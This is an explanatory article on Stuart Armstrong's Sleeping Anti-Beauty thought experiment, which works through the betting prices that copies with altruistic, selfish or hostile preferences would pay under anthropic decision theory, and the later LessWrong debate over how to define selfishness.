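# Sleeping Anti-Beauty: Stuart Armstrong's puzzle of copies with opposed preferences

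## Sleeping Beauty as a question about bets

Sleeping Anti-Beauty is a thought experiment in decision theory and the theory of self-locating belief, which is about uncertainty over who, where or when one is. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, devised it as a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the original, a coin toss determines whether a person wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. In Armstrong's variant, the toss can result in two identical people who want opposite things. The variant is hard to understand without his treatment of the original, in which he asks what Beauty should pay for a bet on the coin instead of the usual question of how confident she should be that it fell heads.

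Adam Elga published the problem under its present name in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (2000). The name came from Robert Stalnaker, who had learned of examples of this kind from unpublished work by Arnold Zuboff. In the version now standard, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday whatever the coin shows, don't tell her what day it is, and put her back to sleep. If the coin fell heads, they don't wake her again during the experiment. If it fell tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. Beauty knows all of this in advance. When she wakes during the experiment, how confident should she be that the coin fell heads?

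The philosopher Nick Bostrom's version, the incubator, has no sleep or drug. A machine tosses the coin and creates one person on heads, or two identical people in separate, identical rooms on tails. Nobody exists before the toss, and each person created faces Beauty's question. Armstrong treats the two stories as variants of one problem, so "copy" can mean either the Tuesday waking or the occupant of the other room. The incubator makes it much easier to imagine the two copies as separate people with separate interests.

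### Halfers and thirders

The halfer answer is that Beauty should still give heads a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. She gave it 1/2 on Sunday, when she was already certain that she would wake up, so waking up teaches her nothing about the coin. The principle behind this answer is the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist in your world. Beauty gives each world the probability of its coin result, then divides that probability equally among the people she might be in that world. In the incubator, this means 1/2 for being the only occupant after heads, and 1/4 for being each of the two occupants after tails.

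Thirders instead count wakings. In a thousand runs of the experiment, about 500 wakings follow heads and 1,000 follow tails, so about a third of all wakings follow heads. The matching principle is the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you reason as if you were drawn at random from all the observers who might exist. The incubator has three possible observers, one after heads and two after tails. The two worlds are equally probable, so each observer has probability 1/3, and so does heads.

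Elga, a thirder, has an argument that doesn't depend on repeating the experiment. Suppose Beauty learned that the coin had fallen tails. She would have no reason to favor Monday over Tuesday, so she should give them equal credence. Now suppose the researchers toss the coin only after the Monday waking, which shouldn't affect what she believes when she wakes. If she then learned that it was Monday, she would know that the fair coin hadn't been tossed yet, so she should give heads and tails equal credence. Her credence in each of the three possibilities (heads on Monday, tails on Monday and tails on Tuesday) should therefore be 1/3.

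Both answers have awkward consequences. Elga grants that his Beauty moves from 1/2 to 1/3 without learning anything new about the world, and that she can foresee the change on Sunday. If a halfer who starts from 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 learns that it is Monday and updates in the ordinary way, her credence in heads rises to 2/3, even if the coin hasn't been tossed yet. David Lewis accepted that figure. Briggs (2009) argues in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony* that halfers don't have to, because they can update their credence in heads only on evidence about what the world is like, and not on evidence about their own place in it.

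In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017), Armstrong points out that the long-run frequency of heads is a third if one counts wakings and a half if one counts experiments. He thinks the usual arguments for assigning probabilities give no way to choose between the two counts, and he concludes that probability is the wrong tool for this problem.

### Why a credence does not set a price

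To turn the puzzle into a decision, Armstrong supposes that at every waking, or in every room, Beauty can buy a coupon for £x that pays £1 if the coin fell tails. An extra pound is always worth the same to her. Her top price is the x at which she is indifferent between buying and refusing. We can't infer her credence in tails from this price, even though one would expect a halfer to pay up to £1/2 and a thirder up to £2/3.

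The trouble starts because the copies are identical. They have the same information, reason in the same way and face the same offer, so one can't buy while the other refuses. (They might randomise, but then both would use the same odds.) Armstrong calls such decisions linked. Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether to take such links into account. A causal decision theorist considers only what an act brings about, and Beauty's buying a coupon doesn't cause her copy to buy one. An evidential decision theorist judges an act by what the agent would expect to be true given that she performs it, and if Beauty buys, she can be sure that her copy does too.

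Suppose Beauty counts a pound as a gain whichever copy wins it. An evidential decision theorist who is a halfer expects from buying

1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is zero at x = 2/3. A causal decision theorist who is a thirder leaves the copy's coupon out, since it will be the same whatever she does, and expects

1/3 · (−x) + 2/3 · (1 − x) = 2/3 − x,

which is also zero at x = 2/3. The halfer has doubled the stakes after tails, and the thirder has doubled the odds. Hence Armstrong's remark that an evidential decision theorist using SSA generally decides as a causal one using SIA does, so that her choices reveal neither her credence nor her decision theory. The same sums for the other two combinations give different prices:

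| Credence in heads | Decision theory | Top price |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | causal | £1/2 |
| 1/2 (SSA) | evidential | £2/3 |
| 1/3 (SIA) | causal | £2/3 |
| 1/3 (SIA) | evidential | £4/5 |

Briggs proves that both kinds of agent accept the same bets for any number of wakings, assuming that the copies choose alike and that taking a bet is no evidence about the coin. Each agent multiplies the payoff in each world by that world's ordinary probability and its number of wakings, adds the results, and accepts the bet if the total is positive.

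The agents in the top and bottom rows are vulnerable to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Briggs describes one from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, aimed at the causal halfer. On Sunday she takes a bet that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking she takes another that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. She considers both bets fair, and a few cents added to each makes them attractive. If the coin lands heads, she loses $15 and wins back $10. If it lands tails, she wins $15 but loses $10 twice. Either way, she loses about $5. An evidential halfer would turn down the second bet because she would see that it loses her $20 in total if the coin lands tails.

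Briggs has a mirror-image Dutch book against the evidential thirder, who will pay up to £4/5 because she counts the second copy twice, once in the odds and once in the stakes. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) disputes that this is a mistake, arguing that if tails is likelier and buying goes with a second purchase, a sensible agent should allow for both facts. In game theory, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies a formal counterpart to the pairings. It considers one-player games in which the player forgets her earlier moves, and uses two notions of equilibrium, one combining evidential decision theory with a halfer rule and the other built on a thirder rule.

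All of these sums assumed that Beauty counts her copy's pound as a gain. Without that assumption, the middle rows no longer agree. An evidential halfer who knows that her copy will also buy, but doesn't care, counts only her own pound, so her top price falls to £1/2. The causal thirder still pays £2/3, because her sum never included her copy's coupon. The assumption is easy to miss in the original story, where Monday's and Tuesday's winnings seem to go into the same purse. Even there, Armstrong says, it isn't obvious that the Monday copy would give up a chocolate so that the Tuesday copy could have three, and it is even less obvious in the incubator. Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*, arguing that when identical observers within one world bet on which of them they are, the credences they act on simply encode how much they care about each observer's winnings.

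### Two prices from one coin

Armstrong proposes leaving out Beauty's credences about who she is and using only what everybody agrees on: the coin is fair, the copies will choose alike, and Beauty has certain preferences. Her preferences then determine which bets she should take, as SSA and SIA were supposed to do.

The first case is a total utilitarian, meaning here an agent who adds up the gains of all the copies. If the copies buy at £x, the single copy loses £x after heads, and the two copies gain £(1 − x) each after tails. The expected total is 1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · 2(1 − x), which is zero at x = 2/3, so she will pay at most £2/3.

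An average utilitarian instead averages the gains from the same purchases over the copies that exist. Two gains of £(1 − x) average £(1 − x), so her expected gain is 1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − x, and she will pay at most £1/2.

At a price of 60p, the total utilitarian buys and the average utilitarian declines. If the coin lands heads, buying loses 60p. If it lands tails, each copy gains 40p, which the total utilitarian counts as 80p and the average utilitarian as 40p. The total utilitarian therefore expects to gain 10p by buying, and the average utilitarian expects to lose 10p. Armstrong calls the total utilitarian's price SIA-like and the average utilitarian's SSA-like, because they are the prices one would naively expect of a thirder and a halfer, but both agents give heads a probability of 1/2 throughout and agree about what both copies will do.

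The average utilitarian's price also depends on whom she averages over. If she also cares about Ω bystanders, who exist however the coin falls and buy nothing, the gain after tails is spread over 2 + Ω people and the loss after heads over 1 + Ω. The most she will pay is then 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω), which is 1/2 with no bystanders, about 0.65 with ten, and approaches 2/3 as Ω grows. SSA has a similar, well-known defect, since its answers depend on the choice of "reference class", the group of observers one imagines being drawn from. Armstrong treats the two problems as the same. The arbitrary choice of a reference class becomes a choice about whom to care about, which seems a more reasonable basis for a decision.

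### Anthropic decision theory

These sums are written from the viewpoint of someone outside the experiment who chooses a policy for all the copies. A copy who has just woken up is inside the experiment, so Armstrong needs a reason for her to follow that policy. He offers three principles, starting with the one he considers most intuitive and ending with the least.

The first is that an agent can bind her later selves, provided they remember the commitment and share her preferences. On Sunday, Beauty can resolve to buy below £2/3, and she will remember this at both wakings. Monday's Beauty can't bind Tuesday's, because the drug erases her memory of Monday. In an earlier version, the post *Anthropic Decision Theory III* (2011), Armstrong wrote that a past self would never give up anything of value to change the decision of a later self with the same knowledge and preferences.

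This settles the original story, but in the incubator version nobody exists beforehand to choose a policy. Armstrong's second principle is that identical agents who face the same choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, should decide alike, however the problem arose. One can therefore add an imaginary original whom the machine copies, let her choose the policy, and carry her answer over. To motivate the principle, Armstrong imagines that Beauty has also forgotten everything before Monday, and that someone offers to sell her those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems she shouldn't pay, because they don't bear on the bet. The 2011 post concedes that some readers will find the assumption that an extra copy makes no difference too strong, and offers an equivalent formulation in which identical agents decide as if a single agent controlled all their choices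 at once.

However, some identical agents want different things. Armstrong's example is two nationalists who live in different countries and both believe "my country right or wrong". They may want opposite outcomes, because "my" refers to a different country for each of them. A preference stated with "I" or "my" is an indexical preference. Two selfish copies are in the same position, because each wants everything for herself and they disagree about who should have it. The first principle doesn't apply to them, since it covers only later selves who share the earlier self's preferences.

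For such agents Armstrong adds a third principle. If two problems allow the same linked choices, and each choice gives every agent the same utility in both problems, then the agents should choose the same way in both. A selfish copy whose payoffs match the average utilitarian's for every linked choice should therefore pay the same price as the average utilitarian. Whether the payoffs do match depends on what "selfish" means. A causal decision theorist can object that the principle tacitly relies on evidential reasoning, because it considers only outcomes in which the copies act together. Armstrong answers that selfish agents could think of the principle as a deal that each would want all the others to keep. That is a reason to want everyone to follow the principle, but a causal decision theorist alone in her room could accept it and still ask why she should follow the principle herself.

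Anthropic decision theory (ADT) extends this approach to agents who are not exact copies. Armstrong calls any restriction on the joint decisions that two agents could reach a linking, and a linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. Identical agents who believe they will choose alike will do so. If they believed they would choose differently, they would still choose alike, so that belief would be false. An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent who would do the same, then maximises her expected utility given that linking, using only the ordinary probabilities of the possible worlds.

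Armstrong does not claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory. When agents differ, several linkings may favour different parties, and ADT gives no answer until the agents agree on how to divide the gains. Exact copies have nothing to negotiate, since neither can expect to gain at the other's expense while both follow the same strategy. Their preferences about each other are still an input to the calculation, which works equally well if each copy counts a pound gained by the other as a pound lost.

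## Armstrong's case: copies that want each other to lose

Armstrong raised the hostile case in early 2011 in *Sleeping Anti-Beauty and the Presumptuous Philosopher*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and decision theory. ADT grew out of his posts there, as he says in *Publication of "Anthropic Decision Theory"*. The first version of the paper, from later in 2011, has a section on Anti-Beauty, the last of the theory's worked examples. By 2017 Armstrong had reduced this section to a footnote, which lists Anti-Beauty among the "more exotic categories" of agent and refers readers to the post.

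### The set-up

The coin, the rooms and the coupon are the same as in the incubator, but the two copies who exist after tails hate each other. Armstrong thinks the setup works best if they are duplicates rather than one person at two times. He suggests that a week after the experiment, somebody wakes all the copies and makes them fight to the death, perhaps because their civilisation prohibits more than one copy of a person. After heads, the single copy has nobody to fight and is unharmed.

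After tails, the copies are in a zero-sum game, in which whatever one gains the other loses. Armstrong adds that they must be entirely selfish apart from their rivalry, and that nobody may offer them goods to consume on the spot. He doesn't explain the second condition, but presumably a chocolate eaten at once would please one copy without hurting the other, while money could go towards a better weapon. Even with money, the fight doesn't guarantee that the gains cancel, since the survivor could still spend her winnings afterwards. It is simplest to stipulate that, after tails, Anti-Beauty counts every pound her copy gains as a pound lost to herself, and vice versa.

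This is an indexical preference, which both copies would put in the same words: "I want to come out ahead of her."

### What Anti-Beauty pays

Suppose Anti-Beauty buys the coupon at £x. If the coin fell heads, she loses £x. If it fell tails, she gains £(1 − x), but her copy has made the same choice and gained the same amount, which Anti-Beauty counts as an equal loss. Her expected gain is

1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · [(1 − x) − (1 − x)] = −x/2,

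which is negative at any price above zero. Her top price is therefore £0. She wouldn't mind having the coupon for nothing, but she has no reason to want it.

A coupon that pays £1 on heads has the opposite result. If she buys it for £x, she gains £(1 − x) after heads. After tails, she and her copy each lose £x, and for her the two losses again cancel. Buying is therefore worth £(1 − x)/2 to her, so she will pay anything up to £1. Even at 99p, she buys for the chance of gaining a penny.

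These prices don't reflect her credence. Armstrong says that she acts as if she were certain of heads, offering odds of "infinity to one", but she knows that the coin is fair and has no reason to rule out tails. She offers those odds because she has nothing to win or lose if the coin lands tails. Similarly, someone who thinks the world might end could still refuse to bet on it, because nobody would be left to pay her.

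### From altruism to hostility

The total utilitarian and Anti-Beauty differ only in how they value the other copy's money, so one formula can cover both, along with everyone in between. Armstrong doesn't give the formula, but it follows from his sums. Let *a* be the value that an agent puts on a pound gained by her copy, when a pound of her own is worth 1. For a total utilitarian *a* is 1, for someone who ignores her copy it is 0, and for Anti-Beauty it is −1. If both copies buy the tails coupon, each of them expects

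1/2 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 + a)(1 − x).

Setting this to zero gives a top price of

x = (1 + a)/(2 + a).

The same steps give a price of 1/(2 + a) for the coupon that pays on heads. The two prices add up to £1, as they should, because someone who holds both coupons is sure to collect £1.

| Value of the copy's pound (a) | Agent | Top price, coupon on tails | Top price, coupon on heads |
|---|---|---|---|
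| 1 | total utilitarian | £2/3 | £1/3 |
| 0 | ignores her copy | £1/2 | £1/2 |
| −1 | Anti-Beauty | £0 | £1 |

The agent bets on tails at odds of 1 + *a* to 1. These odds are 2 to 1 for the total utilitarian, 1 to 1 for the agent who ignores her copy, and 0 to 1 for Anti-Beauty. The coin has the same probability in every row, so the odds vary only with *a*.

The price falls faster as *a* decreases. Going from full altruism to indifference lowers it by about 17p, and going from indifference to full hostility lowers it by another 50p. Anti-Beauty's result doesn't depend on her hatred having exactly the right strength. If she is slightly less hostile, with *a* at −0.9, she will pay about 9p for the tails coupon. If she is more hostile, with *a* at −1.2, she must be paid 25p to take it, because she would then be 25p better off after heads, while after tails she and her copy would each be £1.25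 better off, which she counts as a net loss of 25p.

### Selfishness as a mixture

Armstrong uses Anti-Beauty mainly to analyze selfish copies. In the 2011 paper, he writes that one can correctly model a selfish Beauty as a 50-50 mix of a selfless Beauty and an Anti-Beauty. His selfless Beauty gives all her money to a cause that her copies share, so she bets as a total utilitarian does. In the 2017 footnote, he narrows the claim to psychologically selfish agents, who ignore the other copy after tails but value whichever identical person exists after heads. He also describes the mixture as uncertainty, as if the agent didn't know whether she was a selfless Beauty or an Anti-Beauty.

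The derivation takes one line. Buying is worth 1 − 3x/2 to the total utilitarian and −x/2 to Anti-Beauty. Half of each is

1/2 · (1 − 3x/2) + 1/2 · (−x/2) = 1/2 − x,

which is what buying is worth to a selfish halfer, and it is zero at £1/2. The averaging has to be done on these values. If one averaged the two top prices, £2/3 and £0, the result would be £1/3, which is too low.

The sum works out because, after tails, the altruist adds her copy's gain to her own and Anti-Beauty subtracts it, so adding half of each result leaves only the agent's own gain. This holds for any bet, and would hold even if the copies could choose differently. After heads there is no other copy, and all three agents care about the same person's money. The only other requirement is a common scale, on which a pound of one's own is worth the same to the altruist as to Anti-Beauty.

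Armstrong wants the result because he thinks the altruistic case is settled and the selfish one isn't. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV* (2011), he admits that there seems to be no way to tell what selfish copies should decide, then arrives at £1/2 by comparing their payoffs with an average utilitarian's. The mixture is a second way to get the same price. If we know how friends and enemies should bet, we can work out how people who are indifferent to each other should bet. Whether indifference belongs at that midpoint is disputed.

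But the identity alone doesn't fix the price. Suppose the agent is a thirder who also takes her copy's purchase into account. Buying is then worth 4/3 − 5x/3 to her if she is an altruist and −x/3 if she is an Anti-Beauty. Half of each is 2/3 − x, so the mixture will pay up to £2/3, exactly as a selfish thirder would. Armstrong gets £1/2 because he uses ADT, which calculates both values from the coin's ordinary probabilities. His argument for the selfish price is therefore only as good as his treatment of the altruist and of Anti-Beauty, and he offers much less defence of the Anti-Beauty part.

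### Whether enemies' choices are linked

The weak point is the claim that her copy's purchase cancels her own. Suppose the price is 40p and the coin fell tails. These are Anti-Beauty's gains, counting her copy's winnings as losses:

| | Copy buys | Copy refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **She buys** | 0 | +60p |
| **She refuses** | −60p | 0 |

She is 60p better off if she buys, whatever her copy does. But her copy is in the same position, and if both buy, they end up as well off as if both had refused.

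She doesn't know that the coin fell tails, so she also has to consider the 40p she would lose after heads. If she gives heads a probability of 1/2, her expected gains are:

| | Copy would buy | Copy would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **She buys** | −20p | +10p |
| **She refuses** | −30p | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which buying is defecting. Each copy does better by buying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both buy than if neither does. The same is true at every price between zero and 50p.

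A causal decision theorist buys. Her choice doesn't affect the person in the other room, so she compares the entries within each column, and buying is 10p better in both. Her feelings about her copy don't change her decision, so she still pays up to £1/2 as a halfer and £2/3 as a thirder. An evidential decision theorist compares only the top left and bottom right entries, because she is sure that her copy will do as she does. She refuses at any positive price, whether she is a halfer or a thirder, because tails is worth nothing to her whether she buys or refuses. The evidential halfer and the causal thirder agreed on £2/3 when they valued both copies' money, but now the evidential halfer pays nothing.

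Both sides agree that the copies will choose alike. Two identical causal decision theorists will both buy at 40p, and each can predict that the other will. The sides disagree about whether Anti-Beauty should treat her copy's purchase as part of what she is choosing. Armstrong observes that causal decision theory can itself be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, in which each agent believes the other will maximise her utility as if the two decisions were independent. If both copies believe this, they both buy, and if they believe instead that they are choosing as one, they both refuse, so either belief is true when both hold it. Anti-Beauty expects to lose 20p under the first linking and nothing under the second, so a defender of ADT can argue for the second by appealing only to her own interests.

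This cooperation is odd because the enemies who exist after tails get nothing out of it. Their gains cancel whether they both buy or both refuse. Only the solitary copy after heads benefits, by keeping her 40p, so Anti-Beauty has a reason to cooperate only because she might be that copy.

Identical reasoners make the same choice whether or not they wish each other well, so hatred doesn't weaken the link between the copies' choices. Anyone who counts a friendly copy's purchase when working out the altruist's £2/3 should also count a hostile copy's purchase here. But hatred does remove another defence of the linked answer, one that a causal decision theorist could accept. That defence relies on the altruist's Sunday self sharing her later selves' goal. Her Sunday resolution causes both purchases, so nobody has to treat one waking's choice as evidence about another's.

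Anti-Beauty has no such earlier self. Suppose an original knows that the machine will copy her after tails and that the copies will have opposed preferences, so she can't share both. If she stays neutral and averages over the people she might become, tails is worth nothing to her whatever the copies do, and she will want them to refuse, as ADT recommends. But neither copy will be neutral once she exists. A copy who reasons causally at 40p will see that she can do better by buying, and that the original who made the promise didn't share her preferences.

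Armstrong imagines a "mystical" brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with anyone else who does. He says a causal decision theorist would decline the brand, but a common ancestor would want all her descendants to have it. The neutral original would certainly want to brand the two enemies. The brand would work only because it removes their choice, so it doesn't give an unbranded copy a reason to refuse the coupon.

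That leaves Armstrong's third principle, which requires the same choice wherever the linked payoffs match. Anti-Beauty can be compared with two friendly copies in an experiment where the organisers cancel all bets after tails. They too lose £x after heads if they buy, and gain nothing after tails whatever they do. They should obviously refuse, so the third principle implies that Anti-Beauty should refuse too. But the two cases look equivalent only if one ignores the possibility that only one copy buys. After tails, a lone purchase would be worth 60p to Anti-Beauty but nothing to the friendly copies. The principle leaves out this difference, which is the causal decision theorist's old objection to it. Armstrong suggests that selfish agents could think of the principle as a deal, but that doesn't help much here, because each enemy would most like the other to keep the deal while she breaks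 it.

The problem with promises gets worse once a copy learns which one she is. Wei Dai, a commenter on Armstrong's post, asked what a selfish Beauty should pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads if she is first told that she is in Room 1, which is occupied whichever way the coin lands. Armstrong answered that she would commit in advance to paying up to $2/3, because after tails there is an even chance that the other copy will be in Room 1 and have to pay. Once she knows that she is in Room 1, she will want to pay only up to $1/2. The news changes her preferences as well as her information, because she now cares only about the occupant of Room 1. Armstrong concedes that if she breaks her commitment, she may be open to a money pump, the trading equivalent of a Dutch book.

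The same calculation gives a wider gap for Anti-Beauty. In advance, she thinks she is as likely to be the copy who pays after tails as the one who gains when her rival pays. These outcomes cancel out, so she will commit to any price up to $1. Once she knows she is in Room 1, any loss after tails is hers alone, and her top price falls to 50 cents. At 80 cents, she would promise to buy the ticket but want to refuse it once she learned she was in Room 1.

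## The dispute over whether selfishness lies between altruism and hostility

If a selfish person is an even mixture of an altruist and an Anti-Beauty, her top price for the tails coupon must lie between their prices of £2/3 and £0. Armstrong puts it at £1/2. Beluga, a pseudonymous LessWrong contributor, argued against him in *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* that she should pay up to £2/3, the same as the altruist. If Beluga is right, selfishness can't be halfway between altruism and hostility.

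### A gnome in each room

Beluga begins by supposing that the machine is benevolent and can program a maximum price into the people it creates. If these people are altruists, whether total or average utilitarians, the machine can adopt their goal and will choose the same prices as Armstrong does. But selfish people have no common goal for it to adopt.

Beluga therefore replaces the machine's benevolence with gnomes. A gnome sits in each of two rooms from before the coin toss, and neither knows which room will stay empty if the coin falls heads. A gnome has no goal if its room stays empty. If it sees a person, it takes on that person's goal and advises her whether to buy.

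Before the toss, each gnome faces four equally likely cases. In one, the coin falls heads and its room stays empty. In another, the coin falls heads and its person loses £x by buying. In the remaining two, the coin falls tails and its person gains £(1 − x). Advice to buy is therefore worth

1/4 · 0 + 1/4 · (−x) + 1/2 · (1 − x) = 1/2 − 3x/4,

which is zero at x = 2/3.

The argument is attractive because the gnome has none of Beauty's difficulties. It exists whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the appearance of a person in its room is ordinary evidence, twice as likely after tails as after heads. Halfers and thirders can agree on how it should update. The gnome also shares the selfish person's goals and knowledge, so it is hard to see why she should ignore its advice.

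Beluga thinks the same gnome gives altruists bad advice. Once it has seen a person, it gives tails a probability of 2/3. If it also counts the other person's purchase, it will advise a total utilitarian to pay up to £4/5, which is also the evidential thirder's price. Beluga compares this to a problem from another contributor, Psy-Kosh, in which everyone exists from the start. A coordinator tosses a coin and picks deciders from a group of ten people, one after heads or nine after tails. If the deciders say "yea", a charity gets $100 after heads or $1,000 after tails. If they say "nay", it gets $700 either way. Beforehand, "yea" has an expected value of $550, so the group should plan on "nay". But anyone who learns that she is a decider should think tails nine times as likely as heads, which makes "yea" look worth $910.

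The conflict disappears if each decider personally keeps the payoff, a version that Armstrong and a reader called Manfred worked out in the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post about selfish agents. Before anyone becomes a decider, "yea" is worth $455 to each member of the group and "nay" $350, so the group already plans to say "yea", and becoming a decider gives nobody a reason to change that plan.

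Beluga's gnomes follow the same pattern. An altruist's gnome can care about the people before they exist, including anyone who appears in the other room while its own stays empty. It should therefore follow the plan it would have made before the toss and pay up to £2/3. A selfish person's gnome has nobody to care about if its room stays empty, and its plan and its later advice are both to pay up to £2/3.

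Armstrong replied in the comments by altering the gnome in the empty room. If that gnome doesn't exist, so that every gnome sees a person, the selfish price goes back to £1/2. If it hates the person in the other room, it gains from her loss after heads, and the price rises to £1. He suspected that the result was an artefact of the gnome who sees nobody. Beluga answered that a selfish person should follow a gnome only if it is as indifferent as she is to what happens when she doesn't exist, which rules out a gnome who hates her. Gnomes who appear only alongside people are in the same position as the people, so they can't tell us anything new.

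Armstrong then tried gnomes who adopt the goal of the nearest person. When the coin lands heads, the gnome in the empty room shares the other person's loss, and the price is again £1/2. Another commenter, lackofcheese, objected that a selfish person should ignore this gnome too, because the gnome worries about a world that doesn't matter to her. The disagreement had by then narrowed to whether a selfish person cares what happens to someone who exists instead of her.

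### Three claims about the hater

In the same exchange, Armstrong gave as a reason for the £1/2 price that selfishness is an even mixture of altruism and hatred. Beluga replied that no definition of the altruist and the hater makes this true while also having the altruist pay up to £2/3 and the hater pay nothing.

Beluga tested this by writing out what each agent values. Suppose first that the altruist values her own money plus, after tails, the other person's, and that the hater subtracts the other person's money instead. Over the gnome's four cases, buying is worth

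1/4 · [−x + 0 + 2(1 − x) + 2(1 − x)] = 1 − 5x/4

to the altruist, and

1/4 · [−x + 0 + 0 + 0] = −x/4

to the hater. Half of each is 1/2 − 3x/4, exactly what buying is worth to the selfish person, and the hater pays nothing. But this altruist pays up to £4/5.

Like the evidential thirder, she has counted the other person twice, once in the odds and once in the stakes. She also leaves out the case in which the coin lands heads and only the other person exists, though a real altruist would care that this person loses £x. In Beluga's illustration, a thousand total utilitarians who all reason alike wait in separate rooms while a coin decides whether one or two of them get the offer. Anyone who gets it can correctly infer that tails is twice as likely as heads. If she also doubles the stakes, she will pay up to £4/5, although all thousand would have agreed beforehand to pay no more than £2/3.

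Including the missing loss corrects the altruist's price. Buying is now worth 1/4 · [−x − x + 4(1 − x)] = 1 − 3x/2 to her, which is zero at £2/3. Selfishness stays at the midpoint only if the hater counts that loss as a gain, which makes buying worth 1/4 · [−x + x + 0 + 0] to her. This is zero at any price, so she no longer has a reason to refuse.

Beluga's last attempt keeps the corrected altruist but limits the hatred to worlds in which the hater exists. Her value returns to −x/4 and she again pays nothing. Half of each is then 1/2 − 7x/8, which gives a top price of £4/7, or about 57p, and no longer matches the selfish person's value. Each attempt loses one of the three claims:

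| Altruist pays up to | Hater pays up to | Is the selfish person the even mixture? |
|---|---|---|
| £4/5 | £0 | yes |
| £2/3 | indifferent at every price | yes |
| £2/3 | £0 | no |

Armstrong couldn't see how the £4/5 altruist differed from an ordinary one. They seemed to value the same things in every possible world, and either could make or avoid the mistake of double counting. But lackofcheese pointed out that they differ in the worlds where the agent doesn't exist. Someone could care about everybody's money only if she herself exists. This preference would be odd but not mistaken, and £4/5 is the right price for anyone who has it.

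Hatred divides in the same way. An unconditional hater wants the other person to lose money whether or not the hater herself exists. A conditional hater wants this only if she exists, an attitude lackofcheese suggests calling jealousy. Selfishness is the midpoint between unconditional altruism and unconditional hatred, and between conditional altruism and jealousy. Beluga's last attempt fails because it pairs an unconditional altruist with a jealous hater.

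### Two kinds of selfishness

Both sides were trying to apply updateless decision theory, which LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes as a response to conflicts between what an agent wants at different times. Roughly, the agent follows the policy that looked best before she had observed anything. To choose that policy, she needs preferences over all possible worlds, including those her observations have since ruled out, but "everything to me" doesn't rank the outcomes in a world without her.

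In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai looks at the wider problem. People aren't born with a description of themselves in their brains, so something has to make their values selfish later. One possibility is that an agent starts by caring about everyone, and with each observation stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Such an agent would disagree with her earlier self. If she undid these changes back to her first observation, she would no longer be selfish.

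In October 2014, Armstrong accepted lackofcheese's refined version of the argument in a follow-up post on selfishness in updateless decision theory. He dropped the gnomes and called the two possible people Jack and Roger. After heads, only one of them exists, and it could be either. If Jack cares only about himself, he is indifferent to the world in which only Roger exists, so he should pay up to £2/3.

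But Armstrong also described a selfish Jack who pays £1/2. The people in the incubator are exact duplicates, so "Jack" and "Roger" are only labels. This Jack sees no real difference between existing alone and having a perfect copy exist alone in his place, so he counts the loss after heads whichever of them exists. Armstrong asks whether we would treat a friend differently if we learned that he was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed.

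Beluga, playing devil's advocate, had already raised a similar objection in the comments. In the gnome argument, whoever appears in a given room after heads counts as the same person who would have appeared there after tails. A selfish person has little reason to accept this, on Beluga's objection, because she shares no past with the other possible occupant, and having the same room number seems a poor reason to care about somebody.

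Armstrong concluded that "selfish" is only a partial description. In everyday life a person has a single line of future selves, and both versions of Jack would look after them. They disagree only in cases that ordinary use of the word never had to cover, so Armstrong thought it pointless to argue about which is really selfish. One reader replied that people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about penguins, and that question could still have a best answer. This is a fair objection to Armstrong's inference, but the reader didn't offer a best answer for selfishness.

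The 2017 paper gives the two versions names. The Jack who pays £2/3 is physically selfish: he values only one particular individual, and is indifferent to worlds in which that individual doesn't exist. The Jack who pays £1/2 is psychologically selfish, the kind of agent to whom Armstrong restricts the mixture claim. Armstrong calls the two possible people Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and lists what buying at £x is worth from Sleeping Beauty's point of view. The last two rows here follow from his figures:

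| World | Probability | Total utilitarian | Average utilitarian | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 1 − 3x/2 | 1/2 − x | 1/2 − 3x/4 | 1/2 − x |
| Top price | | £2/3 | £1/2 | £2/3 | £1/2 |

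The two selfish columns differ only in the entry for the world in which only Snow White exists. The psychologically selfish column matches the average utilitarian's in every world, so both agents have the same price under Armstrong's third principle. In 2011, Armstrong had used this match for selfish agents in general. The physically selfish agent's expected value is half the total utilitarian's, but their prices are the same because doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't affect her choices.

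Armstrong adds in a footnote that he doesn't consider selfishness a stable concept, because agents who can change their own definition of it will have a motive to do so. In a simple example from Wei Dai, an egoist is about to be copied, and one of the copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for herself and two for the other. Before the copying, the egoist hopes that this copy will choose the two units, since she could turn out to be either of them, but if the copy is still an egoist, she will take the one unit for herself.

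### The missing enemy

The paper's table has no column for Anti-Beauty, but adding one shows what divides Armstrong from Beluga. If selfishness is the midpoint between altruism and some form of hatred, we can find the hater by doubling the selfish agent's value in each world and subtracting the altruist's. The two kinds of selfishness produce different enemies:

| World | Altruist | Psychologically selfish | Her hater | Physically selfish | Her hater |
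|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Sleeping Beauty exists | −x | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | −x | −x | −x | 0 | +x |
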